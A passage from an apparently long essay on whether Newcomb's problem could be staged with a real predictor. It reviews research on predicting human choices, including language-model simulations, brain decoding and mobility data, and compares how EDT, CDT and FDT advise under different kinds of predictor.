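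*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested small models that return a choice immediately instead of writing out an answer. One of its 24 tasks was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Seven openly available models predicted which of four options people would choose. The best of them, a small relative of Centaur, gave the choice the person made a typical probability of 26%, compared with 25% for blind guessing and 43% for a model made for the task. Namazova and colleagues had also found that Centaur itself did worse than a specialised model on card sorting. On the slot machines, the best of Hou's seven models reached 66%, close to the specialised model's 67%.

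The model that was best at sorting the cards predicted people's choices less accurately than blind guessing did. Predicting those choices requires anticipating people's mistakes, and being good at the task doesn't help with that.

*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) goes further and denies that Centaur is a general model of the mind. It argues that Centaur has only one task, which is to continue a written story about somebody in an experiment. It grants that Centaur does this well, and that is all that matters for prediction. But Centaur can only use what the story contains, so a hesitation or a glance at the exit that would reveal someone's choice helps only if the text mentions it.

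### Forecasting particular people

Some forecasts are only about groups. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) applied Centaur to nine published studies of how programmers read code, with between 14 and 208 participants each. Centaur matched the spread of answers better than Llama did. A spread of answers is an estimate of q. Newcomb's predictor could use it to estimate how many people will take one box, but not to decide whether to fill the box for the person about to choose.

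Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report the largest gain from personal information in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and a computer program interviewed each by voice for about two hours. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers then gave a language model information about one person at a time and asked it to answer the survey questions as that person would. They withheld the person's answer to the question being forecast. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

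| Basis of the forecast | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on age, sex, race and similar details were about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together raised accuracy by 13.5 points over that baseline, about two thirds of the gap between it and the rate at which participants agreed with themselves. The forecaster also needs less than two hours of interview. With a random fifth of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

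Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a far less encouraging result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built language-model "twins" of real people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on 1,784 of those people and on their twins. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job.

A twin's accuracy is 1 if it gives the same answer as the person, and 0.833 if it answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale. Scores on this measure look high because even random answers get 0.629. The twins scored 0.748. A model given only the person's demographic details scored 0.746, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. The twins were somewhat better than the demographic model at ranking people. Their answers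 had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of their human counterparts, compared with 0.145 for demographic details alone, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The same twins had looked better in an earlier test. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that its 2,058 participants' twins reached an accuracy of about 0.72, or 88% of the participants' consistency with themselves. Peng and colleagues note that nobody had then compared the twins with a model given only demographic details. Without that comparison, the 88% could be mistaken for evidence that the twins captured what was particular to each person.

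Park and colleagues probably found so much more than Peng and colleagues partly because they forecast attitudes from a person's other attitudes and from a life story that often covered the same ground. By their estimate, the interviews contain explicit answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and grounds for inferring the answers to four in ten more. Peng and colleagues asked about situations that were new to the participants, which is closer to asking someone about two boxes for the first time. Park and colleagues also used a more recent language model, so progress in the models may explain some of the difference.

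Their own data suggest that the subject of the forecast matters. The participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they could share with a stranger, trust one or betray one. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each forecast missed:

| Basis of the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Interview and survey answers together | 0.29 |
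| The average choice in the sample | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 0.27 |
| The person's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

The simulations based on two hours of conversation did no better than giving everyone the average choice. They overpredicted the choices that earned the most money. Participants' choices matched their own choices two weeks later more closely than any of these forecasts did, so each person had some stable tendency that was missing from the interviews or that the model didn't use. This matters for the driver in the desert, because paying her means giving up money for someone who can no longer do anything for you, which is more like the games than a survey about religion or politics.

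### Signals from the brain

Brain scans can predict simple choices slightly better than chance. In a 2008 experiment, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked fourteen volunteers in a scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt like it, and to report when they had decided. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns which patterns of brain activity precede which choice. According to the review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, the classifier was right 55–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, up to seven seconds before people said they had decided. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner and reached 57%.

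The brain signal behind this 60% accuracy could be an early leaning that the person often reverses, or a finished decision that the scanner reads badly. Another review, *Free Will and Neuroscience*, describes the result as an unconscious brain process having already "decided" what the person will do, but 60% accuracy doesn't support that. If the decision were complete and the scanner could read it, the forecasts would nearly always be right.

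People are bad at producing random sequences, so each press gives some information about the next. In *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, Lages and Jaworska (2012) ran the task without a scanner and trained a simple classifier on people's previous presses. The classifier predicted the next press about as well as the brain scans had. Lages and Jaworska suspected that the scans might just be detecting traces of the previous choice.

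Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, accepted the first point and tested the second. In their own data, the previous press predicted the next with 62–64% accuracy. But if the scanner were only detecting the previous press, it would have to detect it extremely well. Suppose it identifies the previous press with accuracy d, and that the previous press predicts the next one with 63% accuracy. The chance of forecasting the next press correctly is then

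0.63 × d + 0.37 × (1 − d)

This reaches 60% only if d is about 88%. Soon and colleagues therefore reran the analysis, using the classifier to identify the previous press instead of the next. It couldn't identify the previous press at all, so the brain signal seems to be about the coming choice.

The source of a method's accuracy matters for understanding the brain, but not for predicting choices, and a record of past button presses predicted them at least as well as a brain scanner did. Neither method would work on someone who faces the boxes once, because the record needs earlier presses and the scanner's classifier needs many earlier examples of the brain activity that precedes each choice.

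Predictions are more accurate close to the act. Salvaris and Haggard (2014), in *Decoding Intention at Sensorimotor Timescales*, trained twelve people to imagine hand movements in a way that electrodes could pick up, then identified with over 83% accuracy which hand they intended to move. Their method works on timescales under a second, which is too late for Newcomb's predictor.

### Where people go and how their lives turn out

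Outside the laboratory, the most quoted figure for human predictability is 93%. Chaoming Song and colleagues derived it in 2010 from three months of records showing the nearest phone mast, hour by hour, for 50,000 mobile phone users. The figure is the best accuracy that any forecaster using those records could reach, not the accuracy of actual forecasts. The team calculated it by measuring how much uncertainty remains about a person's next location, given where that person has been before.

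If the uncertainty is S bits and the person moves among N places, the highest possible accuracy Π satisfies

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the forecast is right, and the last is the uncertainty about where the person is if it is wrong. For a typical user, S was about 0.8 bits, less than the uncertainty of a coin toss. With 75 places, this means forecasts can be right at most 93% of the time. Simply naming the place where the person is most often found at that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time.

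Most of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. Someone who is at home at 2 a.m. will nearly always be at home at 3 a.m. In 2017, Ikanovic and Mollgaard removed this effect by asking only where a person would go next after leaving a place. In satellite positioning data from 604 people in Copenhagen, the upper limit on predictability fell to about 71%. That is still high for a choice among many places, but it depends on habit. A forecaster can't use a long record of where someone goes on Tuesdays to predict what that person will do in an entirely new situation.

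The Fragile Families Challenge, reported by Matthew Salganik and colleagues in 2020, is the usual evidence that people's lives are hard to predict. It used data from a long-running American study that had followed thousands of children since their birth around 2000. The organisers gave 160 research teams almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years up to the child's ninth. The teams had to predict six outcomes for when the child was fifteen, including school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job.

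The organisers scored the forecasts on families whose outcomes they had withheld. A score of 0 meant no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 meant perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the most elaborate methods. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the outcomes were so hard to predict. They concluded in a 2024 study that such unpredictability should be expected even with large datasets and complex methods, partly because important events happen after data collection ends or are never recorded.

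These results are weak evidence against a Newcomb predictor, because a carer who loses a job has usually not chosen to, and an eviction depends on the landlord. The forecasts also reached six years ahead, while a Newcomb predictor only has to predict what one person will decide in the next few minutes, in a closed room where little else can happen. The Challenge does show that thousands of facts about a person can add almost nothing to four well-chosen ones. Peng and colleagues found much the same when they added hundreds of answers to a few demographic details.

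### One considered choice by someone with a reason to mislead

The high scores come from repeated behaviour. Lloyd's wife could predict his order because he had eaten the same lunch for years, and phone records can be used to predict commuters' movements because those are repetitive too. The person choosing in Newcomb's problem has no such history with the boxes and may think hard before acting.

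Thinking hard doesn't necessarily make a person less predictable. A snap decision may depend on a passing mood, but careful reasoning will often lead someone to the conclusion that their lasting views support. When Park and colleagues repeated a survey after two weeks, participants gave the same answer about four times in five. A forecaster might therefore do well by finding out what a person already thinks about the problem. Anyone who has read Neal's paper can forecast from the paper alone that he would take both boxes. For people who have never heard of the problem, the forecaster has to work from their other opinions and habits, and the results from new situations and money games suggest that these would help only a little.

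A chooser may also try to be unpredictable, but this is hard. Aaronson had students at Berkeley type the letters f and d as randomly as they could while a simple program guessed each next letter. For most students, the program was right at least 70% of the time. Aaronson couldn't beat it either, although he had written it. One student did hold it to 50%, and said he had just used his free will. Flipping a coin would also hold the program to about 50%, but Nozick's rules for Newcomb's problem penalize choosing at random.

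But of the people who face the boxes, only two-boxers gain from misleading the predictor into taking them for one-boxers, since one-boxers want to be predicted correctly. Suppose a predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers, while half of the two-boxers fool it. Taking one box is then worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $501,000, so the predictor is still useful. It becomes useless only if two-boxers pass for one-boxers about as often as real one-boxers do. The studies above don't measure how many two-boxers would succeed, because nobody in them stood to win money by misleading the forecaster.

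## Whether Newcomb's problem could be staged with an ordinary predictor

With the usual prizes, Newcomb's predictor would need to be only slightly better than chance, but several philosophers doubt that a real person could ever face the problem.

J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies everything that readers naturally take the story to include. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, wrote in 2014 that even a version in which the predictor is right only 90% of the time is a "science-fictional situation that never has faced and never will face any real person". In a chapter of Ahmed's collection *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), José Luis Bermúdez examined the real-life examples other writers had proposed and rejected them all. He challenged his opponents to describe a case in full and explain convincingly how a rational chooser could come to hold the probabilities it requires.

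In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Slezak (2005) argues that the story is incoherent. Suppose the predictor scans the chooser's brain. Only the brain state at the moment of decision settles the choice, and by then the predictor has already filled the box. If the predictor relies on an earlier state, the chooser might still choose differently, but Slezak thinks the story rules this out because the predictor would foresee any such trick. However, the predictor in his version is right only 95% of the time. An earlier brain state can be a good guide to a later decision without being a perfect one, and the 5% of predictions that are wrong can include those about people who change their minds.

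In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* (2021), Wolfgang Schwarz replies to Ahmed that the chooser only has to believe that someone has predicted the choice, so nobody has to find a good predictor. He imagines an experimenter who gives you a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter then shows you an opaque box and a transparent box containing $10, and says that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill. The opaque box now holds $1,000 for your favourite charity if you took only that box yesterday, and nothing if you took both. You have watched the experimenter correctly predict what other people would do, although those people may have been actors. Schwarz thinks many people would be more than 80% confident that the experimenter was telling the truth.

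If such a drug existed, an experimenter could use the subject's choice on the first day as a real prediction of their choice on the second. But even this version would require a lie, because what the experimenter tells the subject on the first day about the previous day would be false.

### A predictor that sorts people into groups

Neal takes up Bermúdez's challenge with a predictor that uses ordinary statistics. It bases each prediction on a few facts about the chooser and on how often people with the same combination of facts take one box. His examples are whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four facts divide people into 16 groups. A fact can improve the prediction without influencing the choice. Height probably has little effect on anyone's reasoning, but a shorter person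 is more likely to be a woman, and women may choose differently from men.

He works an example with just two groups. The larger contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members would take one box. The smaller contains the other 20%, and 55% of its members would take one box. Among 10,000 people, that makes:

| | Would take one box | Would take both |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (8,000 people) | 400 | 7,600 |
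| Smaller group (2,000 people) | 1,100 | 900 |
| Total | 1,500 | 8,500 |

The obvious method is to forecast whatever most members of a group do. The predictor would then correctly predict 1,100 of the 1,500 one-boxers (73.3%) and 7,600 of the 8,500 two-boxers (89.4%). But the standard problem has the same accuracy, R, for both acts. To match the two rates, the predictor has to identify more of the one-boxers, and the 400 it misses are all in the larger group. It can't tell which members they are, so it has to forecast "one box" for some members of that group at random.

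Let p be the probability that it does so for any given member. It continues to forecast "one box" for everyone in the smaller group. Its accuracy is the same for both acts when

(400p + 1,100) / 1,500 = 7,600 × (1 − p) / 8,500

This gives p = 0.139, and both sides then equal 0.770. Taking one box yields about $770,000 on average, and taking both yields about $231,000.

The predictor randomises only so that it can truthfully announce a single accuracy figure for both acts. Randomising lowers its overall accuracy from 87% to 77%, which is worse than the 85% it could get by forecasting "two boxes" for everyone. EDT and CDT disagree if the accuracies for the two acts add up to more than 1.001. They do so either way, adding up to 1.627 without randomising and 1.541 with it.

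To be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, a predictor may have to make forecasts that are probably wrong. Suppose that a tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40% take one box, and that everyone else takes both. If the predictor knows only who belongs to the group, it can be at most 94.1% accurate about both types. To reach that, it must forecast "one box" for 94.1% of the group, although most of its members take both.

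The rates in these examples are invented, and real groups may differ much less, but a small difference is enough. If two groups of equal size took one box at rates of 45% and 55%, the obvious method would give an R of 0.55 for both acts. Taking one box would then be worth $550,000, and taking both would be worth $451,000.

### Collecting the data

Neal proposes that the predictor learn these rates by tricking people into making real choices, because their answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what they actually do. The predictor takes a sample from each group, convinces them that a predictor with some accuracy R has already filled their boxes, and records what they take. It can't forecast anything at this stage, so it has to fake its record, perhaps by bribing people to say that it predicted their choices correctly.

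The predictor then checks whether the rates it has found would allow the accuracy it claimed. If it told people that R was 0.7 and the data support only 0.65, it draws a new sample and claims a lower R. It repeats this until the claim matches the data. It can then make real forecasts with the accuracy it announces, and once enough people have seen these succeed, it can offer later choosers a true record as evidence.

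The process could conceivably fail if people who hear that R is 0.65 behave in a way that supports only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. Neal thinks this is unlikely because, although a less accurate predictor may persuade more people to take both boxes, there is little reason to expect people to become harder to tell apart.

The number of groups is a more practical difficulty. Twenty yes-or-no facts create more than a million groups, and the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to measure each group separately. Neal suggests a statistical model that considers the facts only in pairs, which needs 231 numbers. The predictor could use the model to sort people into a few bands, such as those with a 10–20% chance of taking one box, and then measure the real rate in each band with a fresh sample. The measured rates would be accurate even if the model were crude.

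### What the chooser knows about herself

An R of 0.77 matters to a chooser only if she believes that it holds for her in particular, and she knows far more about herself than the predictor does. Neal therefore adds a condition about her private knowledge. If B is everything she knows, including how her thinking is going, then

Pr(forecast is right | she takes one box, and B) = R

Pr(forecast is right | she takes both, and B) = R

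Nothing the agent knows should make her think the forecast is more or less likely to be right about her than about other people who make the same choice.

Neal shows how easily the condition fails with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), who favour one-boxing. An oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, interviews contestants before they choose. She asks one of them only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The student takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The story makes fun of her, but Neal points out that she had worked out, or could have, that the opaque box was empty. She knew that Cassandra had based the prediction on her being a philosophy student and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. Taking one box would not have been evidence that it contained the money, so under EDT she should also have taken both.

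In the two-group example, a chooser who knows that she is in the larger group, and knows the predictor's method, gives the million a probability of 0.139 whatever she does. Her expected winnings are therefore $139,000 if she takes one box and $140,000 if she takes both.

Now suppose that the groups depend on something she can't observe, such as a gene variant. Her own choice is then evidence about which group she is in. Of the 1,500 one-boxers, 1,100 are in the smaller group, so if she takes one box, the probability that she belongs there is 0.733. The probability that the million is in the box is

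0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

If she takes both, the probability that she is in the smaller group is only 900/8,500, or 0.106, and the probability of the million is

0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230

Because of her ignorance, the forecast has a 77% chance of being right about her whichever act she chooses. The private-knowledge condition therefore holds, and she faces Newcomb's problem again.

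It can also be enough that she knows which group she belongs to but not how its members choose. If the philosophy student had just arrived from a career in military intelligence and had never heard her classmates discuss the boxes, she might treat her own decision as a sign of what philosophy students generally do, unless she thought her old career made her unlike them. Such ignorance is realistic. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalls that he first assumed nearly everyone would take both boxes, so that a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by always predicting that choice.

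Neal calculated how far a chooser in this position should trust the forecast if R is 0.7. If she begins with no idea how either group behaves, she should give it exactly a 70% chance of being right when the groups are the same size, and 63% when her group is only 20% of the population. The largest departure from 70% that he reports is for a chooser who expects both groups to favour two boxes, but to different degrees. She should give the forecast a 77% chance of being right if she takes one box and only a 29% chance if she takes both.

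EDT and CDT recommend different choices even in her case. The million has a 77% chance of being there if she takes one box and a 71% chance if she takes both, so by EDT's calculation taking one box is worth about $55,000 more. The private-knowledge condition is therefore stricter than necessary, because the two theories conflict as long as her choice gives her a little more evidence about the box than she already had.

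No predictor can rule out every kind of private knowledge. For example, a chooser may think of an argument for taking both boxes that seems brilliant and new, and conclude that the statistics for her group can't reflect it. The predictor can make this less likely by keeping the categories secret, or by making them so narrow that her unusual features are common within her group.

### The tickle defence

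The chooser may also notice which way she is leaning. Philosophers first discussed why such leanings matter when considering a different problem. Susan believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. She would enjoy smoking, but since it would be a sign that she has the lesion, EDT seems to tell her to abstain. Nearly everyone thinks this is bad advice, because abstaining can't remove a lesion.

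Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", which Susan can feel. If she feels it, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. EDT and CDT then both imply that she should smoke.

By the same reasoning, a chooser who can tell what the predictor detected may no longer face a Newcomb problem. Suppose that the predictor detects each chooser's first inclination and puts the million in the box for everyone who leans towards taking one box. Half of the choosers lean each way, and nine in ten act as they first leaned, so R is 0.9. A chooser who notices that she leans towards one box can infer that the million is there, whatever she does next. Her act gives her no further evidence about the million, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Keeping the categories secret doesn't prevent this. If a gene affects the choice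 only through a leaning that she can feel, the leaning gives her as much evidence about the gene as the choice would.

Schwarz doubts that people know their own desires so well. Decision theory asks an agent to choose what is best given her beliefs and desires, which she could do without being able to say what they are. Ahmed suggests that deliberation would reveal a hidden desire, because once Susan decided to smoke, she would become confident that she was going to do it. Schwarz answers that this comes too late. If she is certain that she will smoke, she has already decided, and if she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be further bad news.

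Neal adds that the lesion might affect how people reason rather than what they want. Two people with the same beliefs and desires could then choose differently because one follows EDT and the other CDT. Ellery Eells had dismissed this possibility, arguing that rational people all use the correct rule. But as Neal says, whichever side is right about Newcomb's problem, people on the other side have thought carefully about decision theory for decades and still got it wrong.

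His point is even stronger for the boxes than for smoking. Everyone who faces the boxes wants money and has heard the same rules, so much of the difference in their choices must come from how they reason. Someone who thinks for an hour may have no feeling at the start that reveals what she will choose. The tickle defence therefore works well against a predictor that reads first impulses, but less well against one that detects differences in how people think.

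### Experiments with fictitious predictors

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky put a version of the problem to 40 people in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). After the participants had answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, the experimenters told them that a new program from MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their final choice. One box held 20 points and the second held either 250 or nothing. The experimenters said that 92% of earlier participants who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. On these figures, taking only the second box would earn an average of 230 points and taking both would earn 62.5. Twenty-six participants (65%) took only the second box.

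The prediction program in Shafir and Tversky's experiment did not exist. Afterwards, though, they found a simple rule that used participants' earlier answers to identify 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. With these prizes, one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers if the predictor is right more than 54% of the time. The rule's true accuracy was probably lower than it appeared, because they tested it on the same 40 people they had used to find it. Neal still thinks it plausible that they could have developed a real predictor by repeating the experiment and adjusting the accuracy they claimed to participants.

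He gives several reasons why this wasn't a true Newcomb problem. The claimed accuracy was false, and it differed between the two acts, although he regards that difference as minor. The points were worth only about a dollar, so people may have cared about something other than the money, and they had little reason to question the claim or think for long. It is unclear whether they believed that the program's record applied to them personally. Ahmed suspects they thought it had detected their first inclinations, in which case the tickle defence would apply, but Neal sees little evidence for this. By Schwarz's standard, they did face a Newcomb problem if they believed what they were told.

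Shafir and Tversky chose a computer program as their predictor to discourage the idea that a choice could affect the past. In a 1979 experiment that may not have ruled out that idea, 17 of 19 people took one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports a majority of one-boxers in its first study, but a majority of two-boxers in a second study that did more to rule out backward causation. Some of the one-boxers in earlier experiments may therefore have thought that their choice could affect the past.

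For *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran a much larger experiment with real money, recruiting 1,305 people for four studies. In three of them, participants chose between taking only a closed box, which held either $3 or nothing, and taking the box plus a sure $1. In the largest of these three, 42–45% of those told that an AI had predicted their choice took only the box, compared with 15% of those told that a random generator had filled it. Some participants first chatted with a language model that asked about their attitudes to risk and ended by hinting that it knew what they would do, but this made no detectable difference.

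The AI didn't actually predict anything, and the participants had no information about its accuracy, which they estimated at about 62% on average. With prizes of $1 and $3, accuracy has to exceed 66.7% before EDT favours taking one box. At 62%, the expected value is $1.86 for taking one box and $2.14 for taking both. One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates, so a calculation like this probably doesn't explain why so many people took one box.

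Naito and Shirado also looked for traits that went with one-boxing. Neal is nearly certain that biographical facts would help a predictor, but the study found no association with demographic details or with beliefs about free will. Only a taste for risk and familiarity with AI were associated with the choice. A study of this size could easily miss differences of a few percentage points, which might be all that Neal's predictor needs, but the results suggest that attitudes would be more useful to a predictor than facts such as height.

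No published experiment seems to have filled the boxes according to real forecasts. The usual prizes would make such an experiment very expensive. In Neal's two-group example, the predictor puts a million in 31% of the boxes, and every chooser takes the opaque box, so a thousand choosers would cost about $312 million. With prizes of $1 and $10, the same thousand choosers would cost about $4,000, and a predictor would need an accuracy of only 55%. But with prizes this small, participants might care more about beating the predictor than about an extra dollar, as Neal suspects Shafir and Tversky's participants did.

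## What decision theories advise when the choice has been predicted

Participants in those experiments knew almost nothing about how the supposed predictor worked. An EDT agent can decide with only an accuracy figure that she trusts to apply to her, but under CDT and FDT the right act can depend on how the predictor works.

Taking one box is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a full box by more than K/M, and the theories differ on what counts as raising it. EDT counts any difference between the chance of a full box given that the agent takes one box and the chance given that the agent takes both. CDT counts only a rise that the act would cause, and FDT counts any rise that comes from the output of the agent's decision procedure.

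### Forecasts based on statistics

Suppose first that the predictor sorts people into groups and knows how often each group takes one box. Neal defends taking both boxes by comparing this case to the version of the smoking lesion problem in which the lesion affects how people reason.

Everyone in this version wants to smoke, but those with the lesion tend to follow a rule such as CDT and smoke, while the others tend to abstain. Susan's craving therefore doesn't tell her whether she has the lesion, so the tickle defence fails and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks she should still smoke, since abstaining can't remove the lesion. Similarly, if you noticed that people who reason well get cancer more often than people who reason badly, you would hardly try to avoid cancer by reasoning badly.

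The common causes are harder to picture in Newcomb's problem. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, genes and the books they have read. A predictor somehow uses such differences to reach an R of 0.8. A chooser who is about to take both boxes should expect the opaque one to be empty, though she doesn't know why. Neal argues that if she learned exactly which influences lay behind her choice and the forecast, she would see that she should take both boxes, whatever those influences were. So she doesn't need to know them to decide. Nozick made a similar point by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box and who, whatever he sees there, will hope that she takes both.

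Evidential decision theorists usually reply by asking "Why ain'cha rich?", since one-boxers leave with far more money on average than two-boxers. The two-boxer in Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* answers that it isn't his fault if the predictor rewards only irrational people. Causal theorists add that every one-boxer should have known that taking both boxes would have given them $1,000 more.

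Neal tests the argument about riches on a simpler problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole town. It fills everyone's opaque box if most of the town would take one box, and no one's if most would take both. Choosers learn that 80% of the town would choose the same way, but not which way. A chooser who thinks she is typical should treat her own choice as 80% likely to be the majority's. Under EDT, the expected value of taking one box is therefore $800,000, and of taking both, $201,000. Yet in every town, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

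An evidential theorist could reply by comparing people across towns. If there are equally many towns of each kind, the average one-boxer gets $800,000 and the average two-boxer $201,000, because most one-boxers live in towns with full boxes. Both theorists' averages are correct, but the causal theorist compares people whose boxes have the same contents, while the evidential theorist compares all one-boxers with all two-boxers. When the forecast comes only from statistics about other people, the causal comparison seems the better guide, because the chooser can't move to another town by taking one box.

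The philosopher John Pollock imagined a predictor that uses a gene variant, and a chooser who can have her genes tested before she decides. Once she knows her variant, she knows what is in the opaque box, and nearly everyone agrees that she should take both boxes. Pollock inferred that she should also take both without the test. Ahmed denies that this follows, because her choice is evidence of the opaque box's contents only until she learns the test result.

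Ahmed's answer is consistent, but it has the odd consequence that an EDT agent would refuse a free test and even pay to avoid one. Suppose R is 0.9 and half of all choosers have each variant. The agent expects $900,000 if she takes one box untested. If she has the test, she will take both boxes whatever the result, so she expects $501,000. She would therefore pay up to $399,000 to avoid the test.

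### When the chooser might be the simulation

Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), offers a reason for taking one box that a causal theorist can accept. He claims that a reliable predictor must run a simulation so detailed that it is a copy of the chooser. The chooser then wouldn't be able to tell whether he is the original or the copy. If he is the copy, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet, and his choice will determine what goes into it.

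Neal made a similar argument in 2006 and worked out the sums in 2026. They count money that reaches the real chooser:

| | If you are the real chooser | If you are the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What your choice causes | You take one or both boxes | The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty |
| Gain from one box over both | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 |

With equal odds of being real or simulated, the causal advantage of taking one box is

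1/2 × (−$1,000) + 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends one box. The advantage under CDT doesn't depend on R, because each entry in the bottom row is the same whatever the other copy does. Under EDT the advantage is $999,000 × R, which is nearly twice CDT's figure when R is close to 1, because EDT also counts the good news that the other copy has probably made the same choice.

The odds don't have to be equal. If s is the chance of being the simulation, one box is better when s × M is greater than (1 − s) × K, which means

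s > K/(M + K)

With the usual prizes, CDT favors taking one box once the chance of being a simulation exceeds a threshold of just under one in a thousand, so even a mild suspicion can change what it recommends. Suppose a chooser thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor uses a conscious simulation, and so about a 0.5% chance of being one. Taking one box then has an expected gain of $5,000 from the chance of being simulated and an expected loss of $995 from the chance of being real. Neal's analysis covers only choosers who know how the predictor works.

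The argument assumes that a detailed enough simulation is conscious. Neal bases this on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. Someone who believes that simulations have no experiences can conclude from her own experiences that she is not a simulation. Neal thinks she should then treat the forecast like a statistical one and take both boxes.

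For CDT to recommend taking one box, the simulated chooser must also care about the real one's winnings. She will never spend the money herself, since the predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after she decides. If a chooser wouldn't care about the real person's winnings were she simulated, she should decide as if she were real, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulated chooser thinks almost exactly as the real one does and can never be sure that she isn't the real one. Aaronson, in a reply to a reader, assumes that the goal is to maximise the real person's earnings.

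The assumption about consciousness may be unnecessary for an automaton. A note on the website Constructor Theory assumes only that neither the automaton nor its perfect simulation knows which one it is, because otherwise they would know different things. The simulation must allow that the boxes may still be empty, so it opens one box, and the automaton does the same.

Neal grants that all this may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, because a chooser who might be simulated can't be sure that the predictor has already filled the box. He concludes that CDT gives the right answer with either kind of predictor, and that the appeal of taking one box against a nearly perfect predictor is not evidence for EDT.

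The weak point in Aaronson's version is the claim that good prediction requires a copy of the chooser. A reader of his post pointed out that if the argument became famous, a predictor could forecast one-boxing just by checking whether the chooser accepted it, without simulating anyone. A chooser who knew this would again have a causal reason to take both boxes.

### FDT and the source of the forecast

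An FDT agent takes one box against a predictor that models her reasoning, even if she is certain that she isn't a simulation. In the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, she evaluates each option in three steps:

1. Suppose that her decision procedure outputs "one box" in this problem.
2. Change everything that depends on this output. That includes her act, and also the forecast if the predictor worked it out by modelling the procedure.
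3. Leave everything else as it is, and calculate the expected payoff.

She then does the same for "both boxes" and chooses the better option. In the smoking case, the lesion doesn't depend on the procedure's output, so it stays the same in both calculations and she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent who faces the boxes and then the smoking case does best by taking one box and then smoking. CDT recommends smoking but also taking both boxes, while EDT, without the tickle defence, recommends taking one box and not smoking.

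| How the predictor works | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics unconnected with the agent's procedure | One box | Both | Both |
| A model of the agent's reasoning that isn't conscious | One box | Both | One box |
| A conscious simulation that the agent might be | One box | One box | One box |

The philosopher William MacAskill objected in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that many good predictors belong in the first row. In his example, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor checks only where the chooser comes from. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes, although it is supposed to be attractive because it recommends taking one. MacAskill also imagined a series of predictors, each slightly more like a model of the agent than the last. At some point a tiny change in the predictor would switch FDT's advice, and he found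 it implausible that such a small difference should matter so much.

A defender could reply that dependence comes in degrees. Let d be the probability that the box would be full if the procedure's output were "one box", minus the probability that it would be full if the output were "both". Taking one box is then better by d × M − K, which changes smoothly as the predictors improve and crosses zero when d is 0.001. A sudden switch in advice is not a flaw in itself, since EDT's advice also switches when R passes 0.5005.

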